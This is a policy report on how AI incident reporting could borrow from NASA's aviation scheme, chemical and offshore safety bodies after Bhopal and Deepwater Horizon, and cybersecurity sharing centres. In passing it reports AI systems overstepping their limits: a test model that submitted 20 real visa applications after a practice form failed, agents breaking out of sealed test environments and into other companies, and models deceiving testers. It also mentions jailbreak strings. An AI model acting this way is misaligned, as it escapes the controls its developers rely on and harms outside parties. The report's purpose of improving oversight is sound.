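### Who may report, and what they get in return

An AI steward should accept reports from anyone, including developers' staff, customers, outside researchers and testing suppliers such as Irregular, which saw last summer's pattern before any of its customers did. Railway staff can use NASA's system only if their company has joined. AI engineers should not need their employer's permission to report, because the companies with the most to hide could refuse it.

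Different people often know about different parts of an incident. Wei and Heim cite research on aircraft striking birds and other wildlife, in which most reports came through one central system but at least 10 others also contributed. MIT's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* presents FLARE-AI, a working demonstration of a system for outside researchers to report flaws in AI products. Their reports would complement those from employees, who can see models before release.

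AI engineers have no licence to lose, so the FAA's offer would mean little to them. They risk being fired or sued for breaking a confidentiality agreement. A law would have to protect them from both when they report to the steward in good faith.

Companies need a different kind of protection. The law could stop regulators and private plaintiffs from using a company's report against it, but still let them use its logs and other evidence. It could also waive fines for accidental violations that a company reports within, say, 10 days of discovering them. The waiver should not cover deliberate violations, serious harm or attempts to hide an incident.

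In a comment on Accascina's article, Justin Philip Flores doubts that lawmakers would offer AI companies immunity after the break-ins of 2026. He also points out that controllers can see an aircraft on radar whether or not its pilot files a report, but outsiders often learn of an AI incident only when the company discloses it. This weakens both oversight and the incentive to report, because a company has little reason to seek a waiver for an incident that nobody will discover.

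Random checks of developers' logs could catch unreported incidents, as radar does in aviation. Developers would have more reason to report an incident early if an auditor might find it anyway. Nvidia's Justin Boitano, speaking to Axios, compared the software that runs an AI agent, and tracks everything the agent does, to a flight recorder. Automatic searches of that software's records would also find near misses that nobody had noticed. At Reagan National, flight recorders and radar picked up far more close calls than people reported.

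### One report from start to finish

One case shows how such a system might work. Hoefer describes a model that Anthropic was testing on a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. In May and August 2026, it filed 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed. Anthropic told the government and published an account of the episode in October.

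Suppose an engineer had noticed the first applications in May and reported them to a steward. The steward would first decide whether it could keep the report confidential. NASA passes on reports of crimes with the names attached. But false applications and unauthorised access to computers can be crimes, so an AI steward with the same rule might have to hand over many of the reports it most needs. The steward should refer only cases in which a person acted deliberately or someone suffered serious harm. It should also make sure that the developer tells the State Department, because the victim should not have to wait for the steward to publish a lesson.

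An analyst would then call the engineer to ask whether anyone had told the model to use only the practice form, whether its reasoning showed that it knew the other form was real, and whether it could have submitted a complete application. After the call, the steward would delete the engineer's details and rewrite the report. Parts of this example are invented.

| What the engineer wrote | What other developers would receive |
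|---|---|
| Our new browser agent, due for release in July | An agent that can use websites |
| The practice copy of a US visa form failed to load | The practice version of an official form failed to load |
| The agent found the State Department's form and submitted it | The agent found the real form online and submitted it |
| 3 of 40 runs on 14 May | A small share of runs |
| The original prompt and full transcript | A new test with a broken practice page and a simulated live website |

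The rewritten version leaves out the visa form because State Department staff, or anyone who talked to them, could connect it to Anthropic. It keeps the broken practice page because that probably led the agent to look elsewhere, and other developers can search their own logs for similar failures.

The steward would send the warning within a few days to a named person at every developer, including the one it came from. Each developer would have two weeks to run the test, search its logs and reply that it had found the problem, had not found it or had not checked. The steward would publish how many had replied and, a few months later, what they had learned. Rivals could have known about the problem more than four months before Anthropic's announcement. Anthropic's staff would also have had to look for it again, which might have prevented the applications in August.

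### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

Existing proposals copy different parts of aviation's system. In January 2025, ARI's *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* recommended a voluntary federal hub, with legislation to protect confidentiality. Reporters could choose to reveal their identity only to the hub's staff, and the form would require as little information as possible. A similar plan from FAS, a science policy organisation, cites both NASA's ASRS and the public lists of software flaws that security teams use. Both plans resemble the ASRS most closely, but they would struggle if developers saw as little benefit in joining as the railways did.

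*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also cites the ASRS, and recommends a system for developers and users to report incidents after a model's release. Such a system would collect reports from people who see problems that the developer misses. It would not cover the 2026 break-ins that happened during testing, or the messages that OpenAI's agents exchanged in training.

SAFE comes closer to covering those cases. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) says the group would turn members' confidential reports into tests and rules for detecting similar problems. Its draft calls for neutral governance, with no single company or part of the industry in control. But SAFE has nothing like the FAA's penalty waiver. Cawley (2026), in *Nvidia launches Open Secure AI Alliance*, noted that the alliance behind SAFE had started without the three developers whose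 models were involved in most of the known break-ins.

Accascina objects that no public institution plays NASA's role in SAFE, because governments could take part only as observers. He wants reports to stay confidential and lessons to become public by default, with narrow, reviewable exceptions. The company concerned could correct mistakes and point out dangers, but could not decide alone whether publication was safe. He also wants international bodies to help define incidents and distribute the lessons. Singapore's prime minister has since proposed a voluntary international pilot program, which would cover near misses according to EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026).

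Other proposals would make reporting compulsory. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a bill Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require certain developers to report incidents to the Secretary of Commerce. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (September 2026) would extend existing duties to cover near misses and incidents in training, testing and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of serious cases and a trial of safe harbours for early and candid reports.

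Requiring companies to report near misses would help most when an automatic search can find them. It would help less when identifying a near miss depends on an engineer's judgement, because it is hard to punish a company for not reporting a suspicion that nobody wrote down. Wei and Heim found that reporting systems are rarely effective for both learning and accountability, since fear of punishment discourages frank reports. They suggest a separate system for each purpose. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites a similar proposal for the EU, which would separate reporting from liability and create independent investigators, as aviation does.

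In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) want independent reporting to cover open models and AI agents as well as the leading developers' products. Companies still decide how, when and what to report after an AI system breaks out, as Fischer and Presta (2026) observed on 30 November in *AI Goes Off Script*.

GovAI's plan is the only one of these that clearly addresses what went wrong in Washington. It would require developers to plan how they will fix a failure, have someone check that they fixed it, and make sure the lessons reach the rest of the industry. A voluntary steward could ask for the same things and publish which developers had not replied, but only a regulator could make developers comply.

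## What did chemical and offshore companies share after Bhopal and Deepwater Horizon?

Just after midnight on 3 December 1984, water got into a tank of methyl isocyanate at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and toxic gas escaped. CCPS (2026), the annual report of the Center for Chemical Process Safety, puts the toll at more than 3,000 dead and over 100,000 injured. American chemical companies responded by pooling technical lessons through the Center and signing up to a code of conduct called Responsible Care. Offshore oil companies took similar steps after the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010. None of these schemes put as much pressure on companies as the nuclear industry's INPO did.

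### A database for members only

The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS) is a non-profit within the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, and its members are companies. It runs the Process Safety Incident Database (PSID), which it adapted from Exxon's internal system, according to Vaughan and Kelly's *CCPS Process Safety Incident Database (PSID)*.

Any member company may join PSID, but governments and regulators may not, according to CCPS's *Participation in PSID*. Each company appoints an administrator, who must approve every incident its staff want to submit. The system then removes the names of the company and the person who submitted the incident, and keeps no record of them unless the company arranges otherwise. Under the workflow in CCPS's *PSID Overview*, the company must also approve the screened entry before it goes into the database. The company can therefore stop a report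 at two points, and an engineer cannot bypass it the way a pilot can by reporting directly to NASA.

According to CCPS's *PSID Tutorial*, the original version of the database required companies to describe the incident, the lessons and the changes they had made, and to name the country, the chemicals and the equipment. The year was optional. Leaving it out makes a famous explosion harder to recognise, but readers then can't tell whether the lesson is recent. A scheme for sharing AI incidents could usefully ask developers what they changed, too.

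The *Project Scope* for the incident database of the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS) says that participating companies "should" contribute at least one incident a year and may not discuss the database's contents with outsiders without written approval. The participants' contract says that the project could not exist without strict confidentiality. Powder & Bulk Solids' *7 Chemical Process Safety Resources You Need to Bookmark Now* reports that by late 2021 the database held more than 830 incidents from over two decades. That averages at most about 40 a year. NASA's aviation reporting system usually receives that many reports in a few hours, although CCPS wants only incidents that teach something and asks for much more detail about each.

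### Responsible Care

The Chemical Manufacturers Association launched its Responsible Care programme in October 1989 to improve members' conduct and the industry's reputation. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so accidents at careless companies also hurt the reputations of careful ones.

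Every member of the association had to adopt the programme. Its six codes contained more than 100 practices but no targets for results. The pollution code, for example, called for continuing reductions in waste but set no amount, so a company could start by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year. A board member quoted by King and Lenox in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* described the programme's approach as persuasion without enforcement. The association could expel a persistent offender, but it had never done so when they evaluated the programme in 2000.

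They could measure the results because American factories above a certain size have had to report their releases of toxic chemicals since 1987. Their sample covered 3,606 chemical plants, belonging to about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with what its size and line of business would predict. Of these companies, 130 belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

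Members improved more slowly than non-members, falling behind by 0.045 units a year on a scale where one unit is roughly the typical spread among similar plants. The difference was statistically significant but small, since one company's yearly change typically differed from another's by about 0.4 units.

The result became less certain when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies. That method relies on companies that joined or left during the period, and few did. The estimate for companies was then −0.070, with a standard error of 0.040, which gives a 95% range of

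−0.070 ± 1.96 × 0.040, or about −0.15 to +0.01.

This range includes zero, but any benefit within it would be very small. King and Lenox call the finding that members improved more slowly "weakly supported".

King and Lenox's comparison of total emissions before and after the programme began is more convincing. After 1990, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by about two. The gap stayed significant when they controlled for lasting differences between companies. They suggest that the programme may have helped by turning critics' attention towards companies that had not joined. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by almost half over the period, so members did become cleaner, but membership did not visibly help them do so.

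### Did the programme attract the worst polluters?

In 1990, members polluted more than non-members of similar size in the same business. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses this as adverse selection, in which weak companies join a group to benefit from its good name. A related problem is moral hazard, which here means that a company stops trying once membership protects it from criticism.

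But most of the 1990 members must have joined the trade association before Responsible Care existed, so their pollution isn't evidence that the programme attracted dirtier companies. The companies that joined between 1991 and 1996 are better evidence, and they too were dirtier than similar non-members, though by less. So were those that left. King and Lenox also found that large companies and those with well-known names were more likely to be members, probably because a bad reputation for the industry would hurt them most.

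Routine emissions are also a poor measure of whether companies learned from one another's accidents. The economists Stephen Finger and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran estimated in 2013 that membership reduced accidents by about two thirds. The two results are compatible. An explosion destroys a company's own equipment and stops its production, so the company gains from applying what a rival learned even if nobody checks. It gains much less from cutting emissions that mainly harm its neighbours.

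### Adding outside checks

The industry later changed Responsible Care. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative responded to the research by saying that a modern management system had replaced the codes and that a new compulsory security programme included outside verification. The association then required members to have independent auditors certify their management systems. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, Andrew King writes that the more successful programmes often use outsiders to check compliance, and that his work with Lenox helped to reform Responsible Care.

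Certification makes it harder for a company to join without changing its practices, so membership is less attractive to companies that only want to protect their reputation. But auditors check whether a company has suitable procedures and follows them, so a plant can pass and still release more pollution than its neighbours. There is much less evidence on what certification achieved than on how the programme worked without it.

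Members now also report their accidents every year using a common method, described in the American Chemistry Council's *Process Safety*. Each serious release gets a severity score from 0 to 135. Unlike the original codes, these scores measure results, so they can show whether a company with good procedures also has fewer serious accidents.

### A near-blowout in the North Sea

On 23 December 2009, Transocean's Sedco 711 rig was finishing a well for Shell in the North Sea. The crew was pumping seawater through the well, which left the liquid inside too light to hold back the oil and gas below. A valve deep in the well was supposed to hold them back instead, but it failed, according to OE Digital's *Sedco 711*. Oil and gas pushed drilling fluid up onto the rig, and some of the crew ran to the lifeboats. The blowout preventer, a stack of large emergency valves, then sealed the well, and there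 were no fires or deaths.

Less than four months later, on 20 April 2010, the crew of another Transocean rig, the Deepwater Horizon, was replacing heavy drilling fluid with seawater in BP's Macondo well. The crew was relying on cement at the bottom to hold back the oil and gas, but the cement failed. This time the blowout preventer did not seal the well. Eleven people died, and about five million barrels of oil leaked into the Gulf. On both rigs, the crew reacted late to signs that oil and gas were entering the well.

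Transocean wrote up the North Sea event, but investigators and reporters disagree about whether it warned the Deepwater Horizon crew. CSB (2012), a presentation by the US Chemical Safety Board, which investigated the disaster, says that Transocean did not share its advisory with the crew or anyone else outside the North Sea. gCaptain's *Transocean probe blames decisions* reports that a White House investigation also faulted the company for not passing on the lessons. But Fox News' *Safety warning preceded gulf rig blast* (2015), which carries a *Wall Street Journal* story, reports that a ten-page advisory of 5 April told the crew not to be complacent and to stay focused on controlling the well.

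The Los Angeles Times' *BP, Transocean faulted over preventive efforts in gulf spill* (2012) reports that Transocean did not cooperate with the board's investigation and that the Justice Department sued to make it comply with subpoenas. This probably made it harder for the board to establish who had read what. Even if the *Journal* is right, the warning took 103 days to travel within one company and arrived 15 days before the explosion.

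The Deepwater Horizon crew also had an earlier warning. On 8 March 2010 they reacted late to signs of oil and gas in the well that later blew out. BP investigated only the geology, because it wanted to lose less drilling time, and nobody asked why the crew had reacted late. BP discussed the event with Transocean only informally, never in writing, and the CSB found no sign that Transocean changed anything as a result.

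Confidentiality between competitors explains little of why the North Sea lesson did not reach the Deepwater Horizon crew. Shell and BP competed, but Transocean drilled for both and could have warned its own crews without revealing Shell's secrets. One possible reason is how companies sort events. The North Sea crew was preparing a well for production, while the Deepwater Horizon crew was temporarily closing one, so a manager looking for similar jobs might have missed the connection. A warning about using seawater while only one barrier holds back the oil would have applied to both jobs.

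### What the offshore industry built

The White House commission urged the industry to set up a safety body modelled on INPO. The industry created the Center for Offshore Safety (COS), which helps companies improve their safety management. Companies that account for about two thirds of offshore production take part, according to the National Academies' *Advancing Understanding of Offshore Oil and Gas Systemic Risk* (2023).

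Since 2013 the Center has published "Safety Shares", anonymous accounts of real incidents that members submit voluntarily. Most are one page long, and anyone can download them, including companies outside the Center. Recent ones describe a corroded pipe that fell while workers were dismantling equipment and a pulley that failed during a heavy lift. A supervisor can read one aloud to the crew before a similar job.

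Members of the Center had no deaths in 2023, and their lifting incidents were 51% lower than in 2020. The Center's director, Russell Holmes, credits the programme for these results, but he doesn't compare them with those of companies outside the Center. The National Academies committee found that serious incidents in the Center's figures fell in 2021 after rising for several years, and that these changes seemed to reflect injuries to workers rather than the risk of another blowout.

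The government built a separate system, SafeOCS. The offshore safety regulator, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, pays for it, but the Bureau of Transportation Statistics runs it. A 2002 law bars anyone from using the reports it collects for enforcement or as evidence in court, and staff who reveal them can face criminal penalties.

The regulator first wanted individual workers to report near misses, and in 2015 the Bureau of Transportation Statistics expected up to about 730 reports a year. *SafeOCS Industry Safety Data* (Collia and Moreau, 2019) explains that companies preferred to check the details and send the information themselves. In a pilot, nine companies submitted 8,631 events from 2014 to 2017, or roughly 2,200 a year. Companies could use their own formats, which saved them work, and the Bureau's analysts converted the data to a common format and merged duplicate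 reports.

Companies shared an impressive number of events, but about 80% had already caused some harm or damage, even though the scheme was originally set up to share near misses. Companies classed over half of the events as matters of personal safety. One published lesson was that many falls resulted from defects in the metal grating that workers walk on, which is useful to know but does not help prevent a blowout.

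By 2023, companies accounting for 92% of offshore production were sending data voluntarily. But contractors do at least 80% of the work offshore, and not all of them took part. The National Academies committee also found that SafeOCS took more than a decade to begin publishing consistent indicators, partly because companies still worried about legal liability despite the protections. The data could not yet show whether the risk of a major disaster had fallen.

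SafeOCS also collects the reports that companies must file when safety equipment fails. In 2017, 18 of the 25 active operators reported 1,129 failures of blowout preventer parts, according to Safety+Health's *Annual report details offshore drilling equipment failures, calls for data sharing*. Most of the news since mid-2024 in SafeOCS's *Latest Updates* (2026) concerns these mandatory reports. A January 2026 report analyses failures of a type of underground safety valve. With help from the manufacturers, the analysts grouped valves by shared design features, so a company can learn from failures of similar valves made by other manufacturers.

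| Scheme | Who reports | Volume | Who can read the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCPS database | Member companies, voluntarily | More than 830 incidents in over two decades | Participating companies |
| Safety Shares | COS members, voluntarily | Selected incidents, about a page each | Anyone |
| SafeOCS near-miss programme | Companies, voluntarily | 8,631 events in the pilot | Anyone, as combined figures |
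| SafeOCS equipment programmes | Operators, by law | 1,129 failures of blowout preventer parts in 2017 | Anyone, as combined figures |

### How far does this carry over to AI developers?

A careless AI developer that joins the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) to look responsible will also receive the jailbreaks and test results it most needs. King and Lenox expected dirtier chemical companies to gain most from shared information for the same reason. But the developer's membership does harm if customers and officials take it as proof of safety and ask fewer questions. An outside check on how members respond to warnings would limit that harm.

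Nobody could run a study like King and Lenox's on the FMF today, because AI developers do not publish anything like factories' emissions reports. A rough equivalent would be the number of times a developer's models exceeded their authority per 100,000 test runs, using a definition shared by all developers. This rate could mislead, because a developer that searches its logs thoroughly would seem worse than one that does not. King and Lenox similarly warn that members of Responsible Care may have looked dirtier partly because they reported more accurately.

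The accident study gives some hope for voluntary sharing among AI developers, but only for certain findings. A developer that hears how a rival's agents broke out of a test has its own reasons to fix the problem, since a similar escape could bring lawsuits and stop its research for weeks. But a model that flatters or misleads its users may harm them without doing much harm to its developer. Warnings about such behaviour probably need outside checks, as emissions did.

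Transocean's failure is the most directly relevant to AI developers. The company already had the warning signs, as OpenAI did before the Hugging Face breach. An AI developer has an advantage over a drilling company because it can search all its logs for a pattern in hours and doesn't have to reach crews at sea, but it needs to know what to search for. A notice headed "hacking test" might never reach the team whose web agent filed real visa applications, even though in both cases a model left a practice environment its developer thought was closed.

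The FMF, or a steward, could test this before an emergency by sending each member a harmless practice warning and asking a few weeks later whether the people who train models and build tests had seen it. If they had not, the developer would know that a real warning might also get no further than the security team.

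## What do cybersecurity sharing centres show about free-riding?

Companies in banking, energy, health care and other industries have exchanged warnings about cyberattacks for more than 25 years. Many use information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs), each of which serves one sector. In May 1998, Bill Clinton's Presidential Decision Directive 63 encouraged industries to set up these centres, because private companies own most of the computer systems on which the United States depends. The financial sector opened its centre, now called FS-ISAC, in 1999.

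ISACs don't usually publish how much each member contributes. But the US government runs a similar exchange, and its inspectors have counted the contributions and found that a handful of participants supply most of the warnings.

### How a warning travels

Banks, insurers, payment companies and similar firms pay to belong to FS-ISAC. They send one another "indicators", the technical traces of an attack, such as the address of a malicious website or the digital fingerprint of a harmful file. A member can submit a warning under its own name or anonymously, and adds a traffic-light label to show how far recipients may pass it on.

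| Label | Who may see the warning |
|---|---|
| Red | Only the people who received it |
| Amber | People in the recipient's organisation, and its clients, who need to know; a stricter version leaves out the clients |
| Green | The wider security community, but not the public |
| Clear | Anyone |

Suppose an employee at Bank A opens a fake invoice, which installs a program that contacts the attackers' website. Bank A's security staff send the site's address and the file's fingerprint to FS-ISAC, without the bank's name. Bank B searches its own logs for the address and finds that two of its computers contacted the site last night. It disconnects them before the attackers can steal anything.

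If the label allows it, FS-ISAC can pass the indicator to Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), a free government service that reaches other sectors. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), has run AIS since 2016. According to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), software checks the indicator for personal information and sends doubtful cases to a human reviewer, and CISA removes the sender's identity before passing the indicator directly to participants' computers. A hospital's firewall could then block the site without anyone at the hospital reading a message.

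Warnings about attacks on banks are among the easiest to share. Bank A reveals only that criminals attacked it, which happens to every bank. Bank B can check the warning in minutes without knowing who sent it.

### The 2015 Act

Companies still worried that sharing might break privacy or antitrust law or expose them to lawsuits. Congress responded with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats* lets companies exchange indicators and defensive measures for cybersecurity purposes, regardless of other laws. The sender must first remove personal details unrelated to the threat. The recipient must respect any lawful limits the sender sets, which gives the traffic-light labels some legal force.

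The law's antitrust clause lets companies exchange indicators, or help one another deal with an attack, without violating antitrust law. It doesn't cover price-fixing, boycotts, or exchanges of customer lists or competitive plans. Senators Schiff and Banks modelled their AI bill on this law.

*Protection from liability*, a section of the U.S. Code, requires courts to dismiss lawsuits over sharing or receiving a cyber threat indicator. Under this section, receiving an indicator creates no duty to act on it, so a company's lawyers have less reason to refuse warnings that its staff may not have time to read. Information shared under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act is also exempt from public-records laws.

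Congress wrote the Act to last ten years, and it expired on 30 September 2025. Congress revived it on 12 November, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through January 2026*. It lapsed again on 30 January 2026, and a funding law of 3 February extended it to 30 September, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026*. The February extension was retroactive to the first expiry, according to Wiley Connect's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*. Companies that had kept sharing during the gaps so regained their protection, but they couldn't have counted on that at the time. Another stopgap then moved the expiry date to 11 December 2026, according to DiMolfetta's (2026) *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*.

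In early December 2026 the Act was days from expiring again. Starks (2026) reported in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* that 35 business groups had asked Congress to put a ten-year renewal in the annual defence bill. There was one in the House version of the bill but not in the Senate version. According to MeriTalk, negotiators had left a renewal out of the previous year's defence bill.

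The main obstacle to a long renewal is Senator Rand Paul's demand that it stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech, which has little to do with sharing warnings. Paul chairs the responsible committee. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Senator Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, has accused Paul of confusing the Act with the agency that has the same initials.

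### Did legal protection make companies share more?

The lapses unintentionally tested how much the protection matters. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, had warned that companies might share less without it. Its paper *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) even suggested that the market for some security services might collapse.

Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which security companies exchange data on attacks. He told Roll Call in October 2026 that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing, though he thought the uncertainty had possibly discouraged new organisations from starting to share, or from sharing more. This is one person's impression, and companies may have carried on because they expected Congress to restore the law, as it did. But it fits the longer history, since FS-ISAC had operated for 16 years before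 the Act existed, and the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission had said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust problems.

Legal protection probably matters more to newcomers, such as AI developers outside the Frontier Model Forum, than to companies that already have contracts, contacts and habits for sharing information.

Legal protection also did little to keep organisations in the government's programme. AIS lost 65% of its participants from 2020 to 2024, although the Act was in force throughout.

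### Who contributes?

The inspector general of DHS has reviewed AIS every two years. The reviews give these totals:

| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Total | Indicators shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 30 | 74 | 104 | about 180,000 |
| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 188 | 1,732,389 |
| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 252 | 4,407,831 |
| 2019 | 45 | 223 | 268 | 4,584,463 |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 304 | 12,041,366 |
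| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 150 | 9,888,099 |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 135 | 809,844 |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 88 | 1,052,596 |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 105 | 10,281,582 |

Most participants in Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), the US Department of Homeland Security's system for exchanging cyber threat indicators, received indicators but sent none. *DHS Made Limited Progress to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (DHS Office of Inspector General, 2020) found that 2 of 188 participants sent indicators through AIS in 2017, and 9 of 252 did in 2018.

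The AIS programme depended on a few large senders. The inspector general's 2024 review traced most of the 93% fall in indicators between 2020 and 2022 to one federal agency, according to The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report*. That agency had supplied about nine million indicators but stopped because of security concerns about moving data from its own system to AIS.

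The recovery in 2024 also came from one participant, a private cybersecurity platform that joined in March of that year. It supplied 89% of the indicators in the collection open to all participants. Without it, that collection would have held about

0.11 × 4,955,678 ≈ 545,000

indicators, compared with 514,000 the year before. Sharing by everyone else had hardly grown. The yearly totals make the programme look bigger than it is, too, because they count an indicator twice if it appears in both the public and the federal collection.

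Unlike an ordinary member, the platform collects data from its customers and forwards their indicators to AIS, so no security manager has to decide each time whether a warning is worth sending. AI developers could likewise agree to have software forward certain events from their test logs, such as any connection from a sealed environment to the internet.

### Why so few?

A free-rider benefits from other people's warnings and sends little in return. AIS makes this easy because participants receive the same feed whether or not they contribute. The 2015 Act bars federal agencies from making their own sharing conditional on receiving indicators in return, and under the Act nobody gains a right to similar information by sharing. Private groups can set stricter rules. The Cyber Threat Alliance, for example, requires its members to submit a minimum amount of data.

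But free-riding alone can't explain the table. Free-riders have no reason to leave a service they find valuable, yet the number of participants from outside the federal government fell from 252 to 71 in three years. Many evidently didn't think the feed was worth the trouble of receiving it.

In the 2020 review, 11 of 17 participants complained that the indicators lacked context. A hospital that receives only an internet address can't tell who is using it, what they are after, or whether blocking it will cut off a legitimate supplier. Some indicators were false alarms, and six participants had to add information from other sources. The inspectors blamed the poor quality mainly on the lack of contributors. Low value and low participation reinforce each other, because a weak feed gives people little reason to improve it. DHS Office of Inspector General (2022) again found limited progress on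 quality.

Participants who responded to the 2025 review were happier and called AIS useful. However, only 10 of the 135 that inspectors approached gave feedback, and those who had lost interest were presumably less likely to reply.

Fear of exposure was another reason for not sharing. Officials told the inspectors that federal agencies were reluctant to put information in the public collection and that some would share only with other agencies. Others didn't want to spend staff time preparing internal data for outsiders, or believed they had nothing new to offer. The last group aren't really free-riders. A small town's computer department may rarely see an attack before a large bank does, but it can still help everyone by acting on warnings, which leaves attackers one fewer place from which to reach others.

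CISA made the loss of participants worse. It had no staff dedicated to AIS in 2017 and 2018, and the programme's manager spent half her time on it in the first year and a fifth in the second. In May 2022 CISA stopped promoting the service without explanation, and at least one major organisation discovered AIS only through its own research. The pause in promotion can't account for most of the losses, because half of the participants had left by 2021. By 2024 AIS cost about $1 million a month to run, or roughly $114,000 a year for each participant.

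AIS sends data about millions of attacks to organisations with little in common, whereas a few AI developers with similar models could send one another a few dozen detailed warnings a year. Each warning would be more likely to be relevant, and a member that shared nothing would be easier to notice. But if the warnings are as vague as "some models can recognise some tests", developers will stop reading them for the same reasons.

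### An outside attacker or one's own model?

A bank that reports an attack is the victim, so the report does it little harm and may bring sympathy or help. But an AI developer that reports that its agent broke into another company is admitting responsibility, and may have to defend itself against that company.

The 2015 Act suits the first kind much better. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Act doesn't specifically address artificial intelligence, but U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2020) describes a cybersecurity threat broadly, as an action through a computer system that may result in an unauthorised effort to harm the security of a system or its data. This definition doesn't require a human attacker. On a plain reading, the Act would cover some of a developer's warnings but not others, though no court has tested that reading for AI.

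| What a developer might share | Does the Act cover it? |
|---|---|
| Hackers are trying to steal a model | Yes |
| Agents escaped through a flaw in a software store | Yes, for the flaw and how they used it |
| An agent broke into another company's systems | Probably |
| Test machines were online by mistake | Arguably, as a weakness in a procedure that protects a system |
| A jailbreak gets weapons advice out of a model | Doubtful, because the refusal protects the public rather than a computer |
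| Someone is copying a model through distillation | Doubtful, because the Act excludes mere breaches of consumer terms of service |
| A model deceives its testers | Hardly |

Daniel thinks the existing definitions could cover much of what AI requires, but would like Congress to add terms such as distillation attacks.

Even where the Act applies, it protects the message, not the conduct it describes. If OpenAI had told rivals about the Hugging Face break-in under the Act, Hugging Face could still have sued it over the break-in, though nobody could have sued it for sending the warning. The Act also stops officials from regulating a company's lawful activities using indicators sent to the government, but breaking into another company's computers may not be lawful.

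The history of ISACs is therefore encouraging about only half of the problem. Competitors will tell one another about common enemies, even without much legal protection, but banks have had far less practice at disclosing their own misconduct to one another.

### Would coordinated disclosure work for AI models?

Security researchers also share findings through coordinated vulnerability disclosure, which doesn't depend on the recipient giving anything back. Someone who finds a flaw tells the product's maker privately, gives it time to prepare a fix, and then publishes. The normal waiting period is 90 days at Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, and 45 days at the CERT centre at Carnegie Mellon University.

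The deadline pressures a company that would rather do nothing. Publication also brings the finder professional credit and sometimes a payment, while an anonymous contributor to an ISAC gets neither. OpenAI used the private part of this procedure when it told JFrog about the flaw in its software store in July 2026.

A flaw in many companies' products is harder to handle. In June 2017 Google researchers told the chip makers Intel, AMD and Arm about Spectre and Meltdown, weaknesses in the design of most modern processors. The makers of operating systems and the largest cloud companies also needed time to prepare, so the flaws stayed secret for seven months. They became public in January 2018, six days earlier than planned, after outsiders noticed unusual changes to the Linux operating system. Some smaller cloud companies had received no warning, and Intel hadn't told the US government's computer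 emergency team.

If each company that knows a secret had an independent 2% chance of leaking it (an invented figure), the probability of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.98⁶ ≈ 11% for six companies and 1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64% for fifty. The small number of leading AI developers therefore makes leaks less likely, but it also makes it tempting to leave everyone else out.

A bigger difficulty is that flaws in AI models can be harder to repair than flaws in ordinary software, where a company can usually correct the faulty lines of code. In 2023 researchers at Carnegie Mellon and elsewhere found strings of odd characters that made models give harmful answers. They developed the strings on open models, but some also worked on ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude. The researchers told the companies before publishing. A company could block those strings, but anyone could generate new ones by the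 same method. After 90 days such a flaw may be no closer to being repaired, and publishing it in full would mostly help attackers.

A version for AI could therefore separate the notice from the details. At the deadline, the finder would publish the type of flaw, which developers had replied and what each had done, but would keep a dangerous method private for longer. This would work well for jailbreaks, faulty test environments and flaws in software that several developers use. It would work less well for a tendency to deceive, because developers may disagree about whether their models have it and can't say when training will remove it.

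Coordinated disclosure also assumes that the finder is not the maker. A developer that discovers a flaw in its own model can fix it quietly and faces no deadline. Rivals would learn of it only if the developer agreed to treat its own findings as an outsider would, by telling every company that might have the same flaw and setting itself a disclosure deadline.

### The AI-ISAC

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* of July 2025 called for an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) for artificial intelligence, to share information about AI security threats among operators of critical infrastructure, such as power companies and hospitals. The Department of Homeland Security would lead it, together with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the national cyber director's office.

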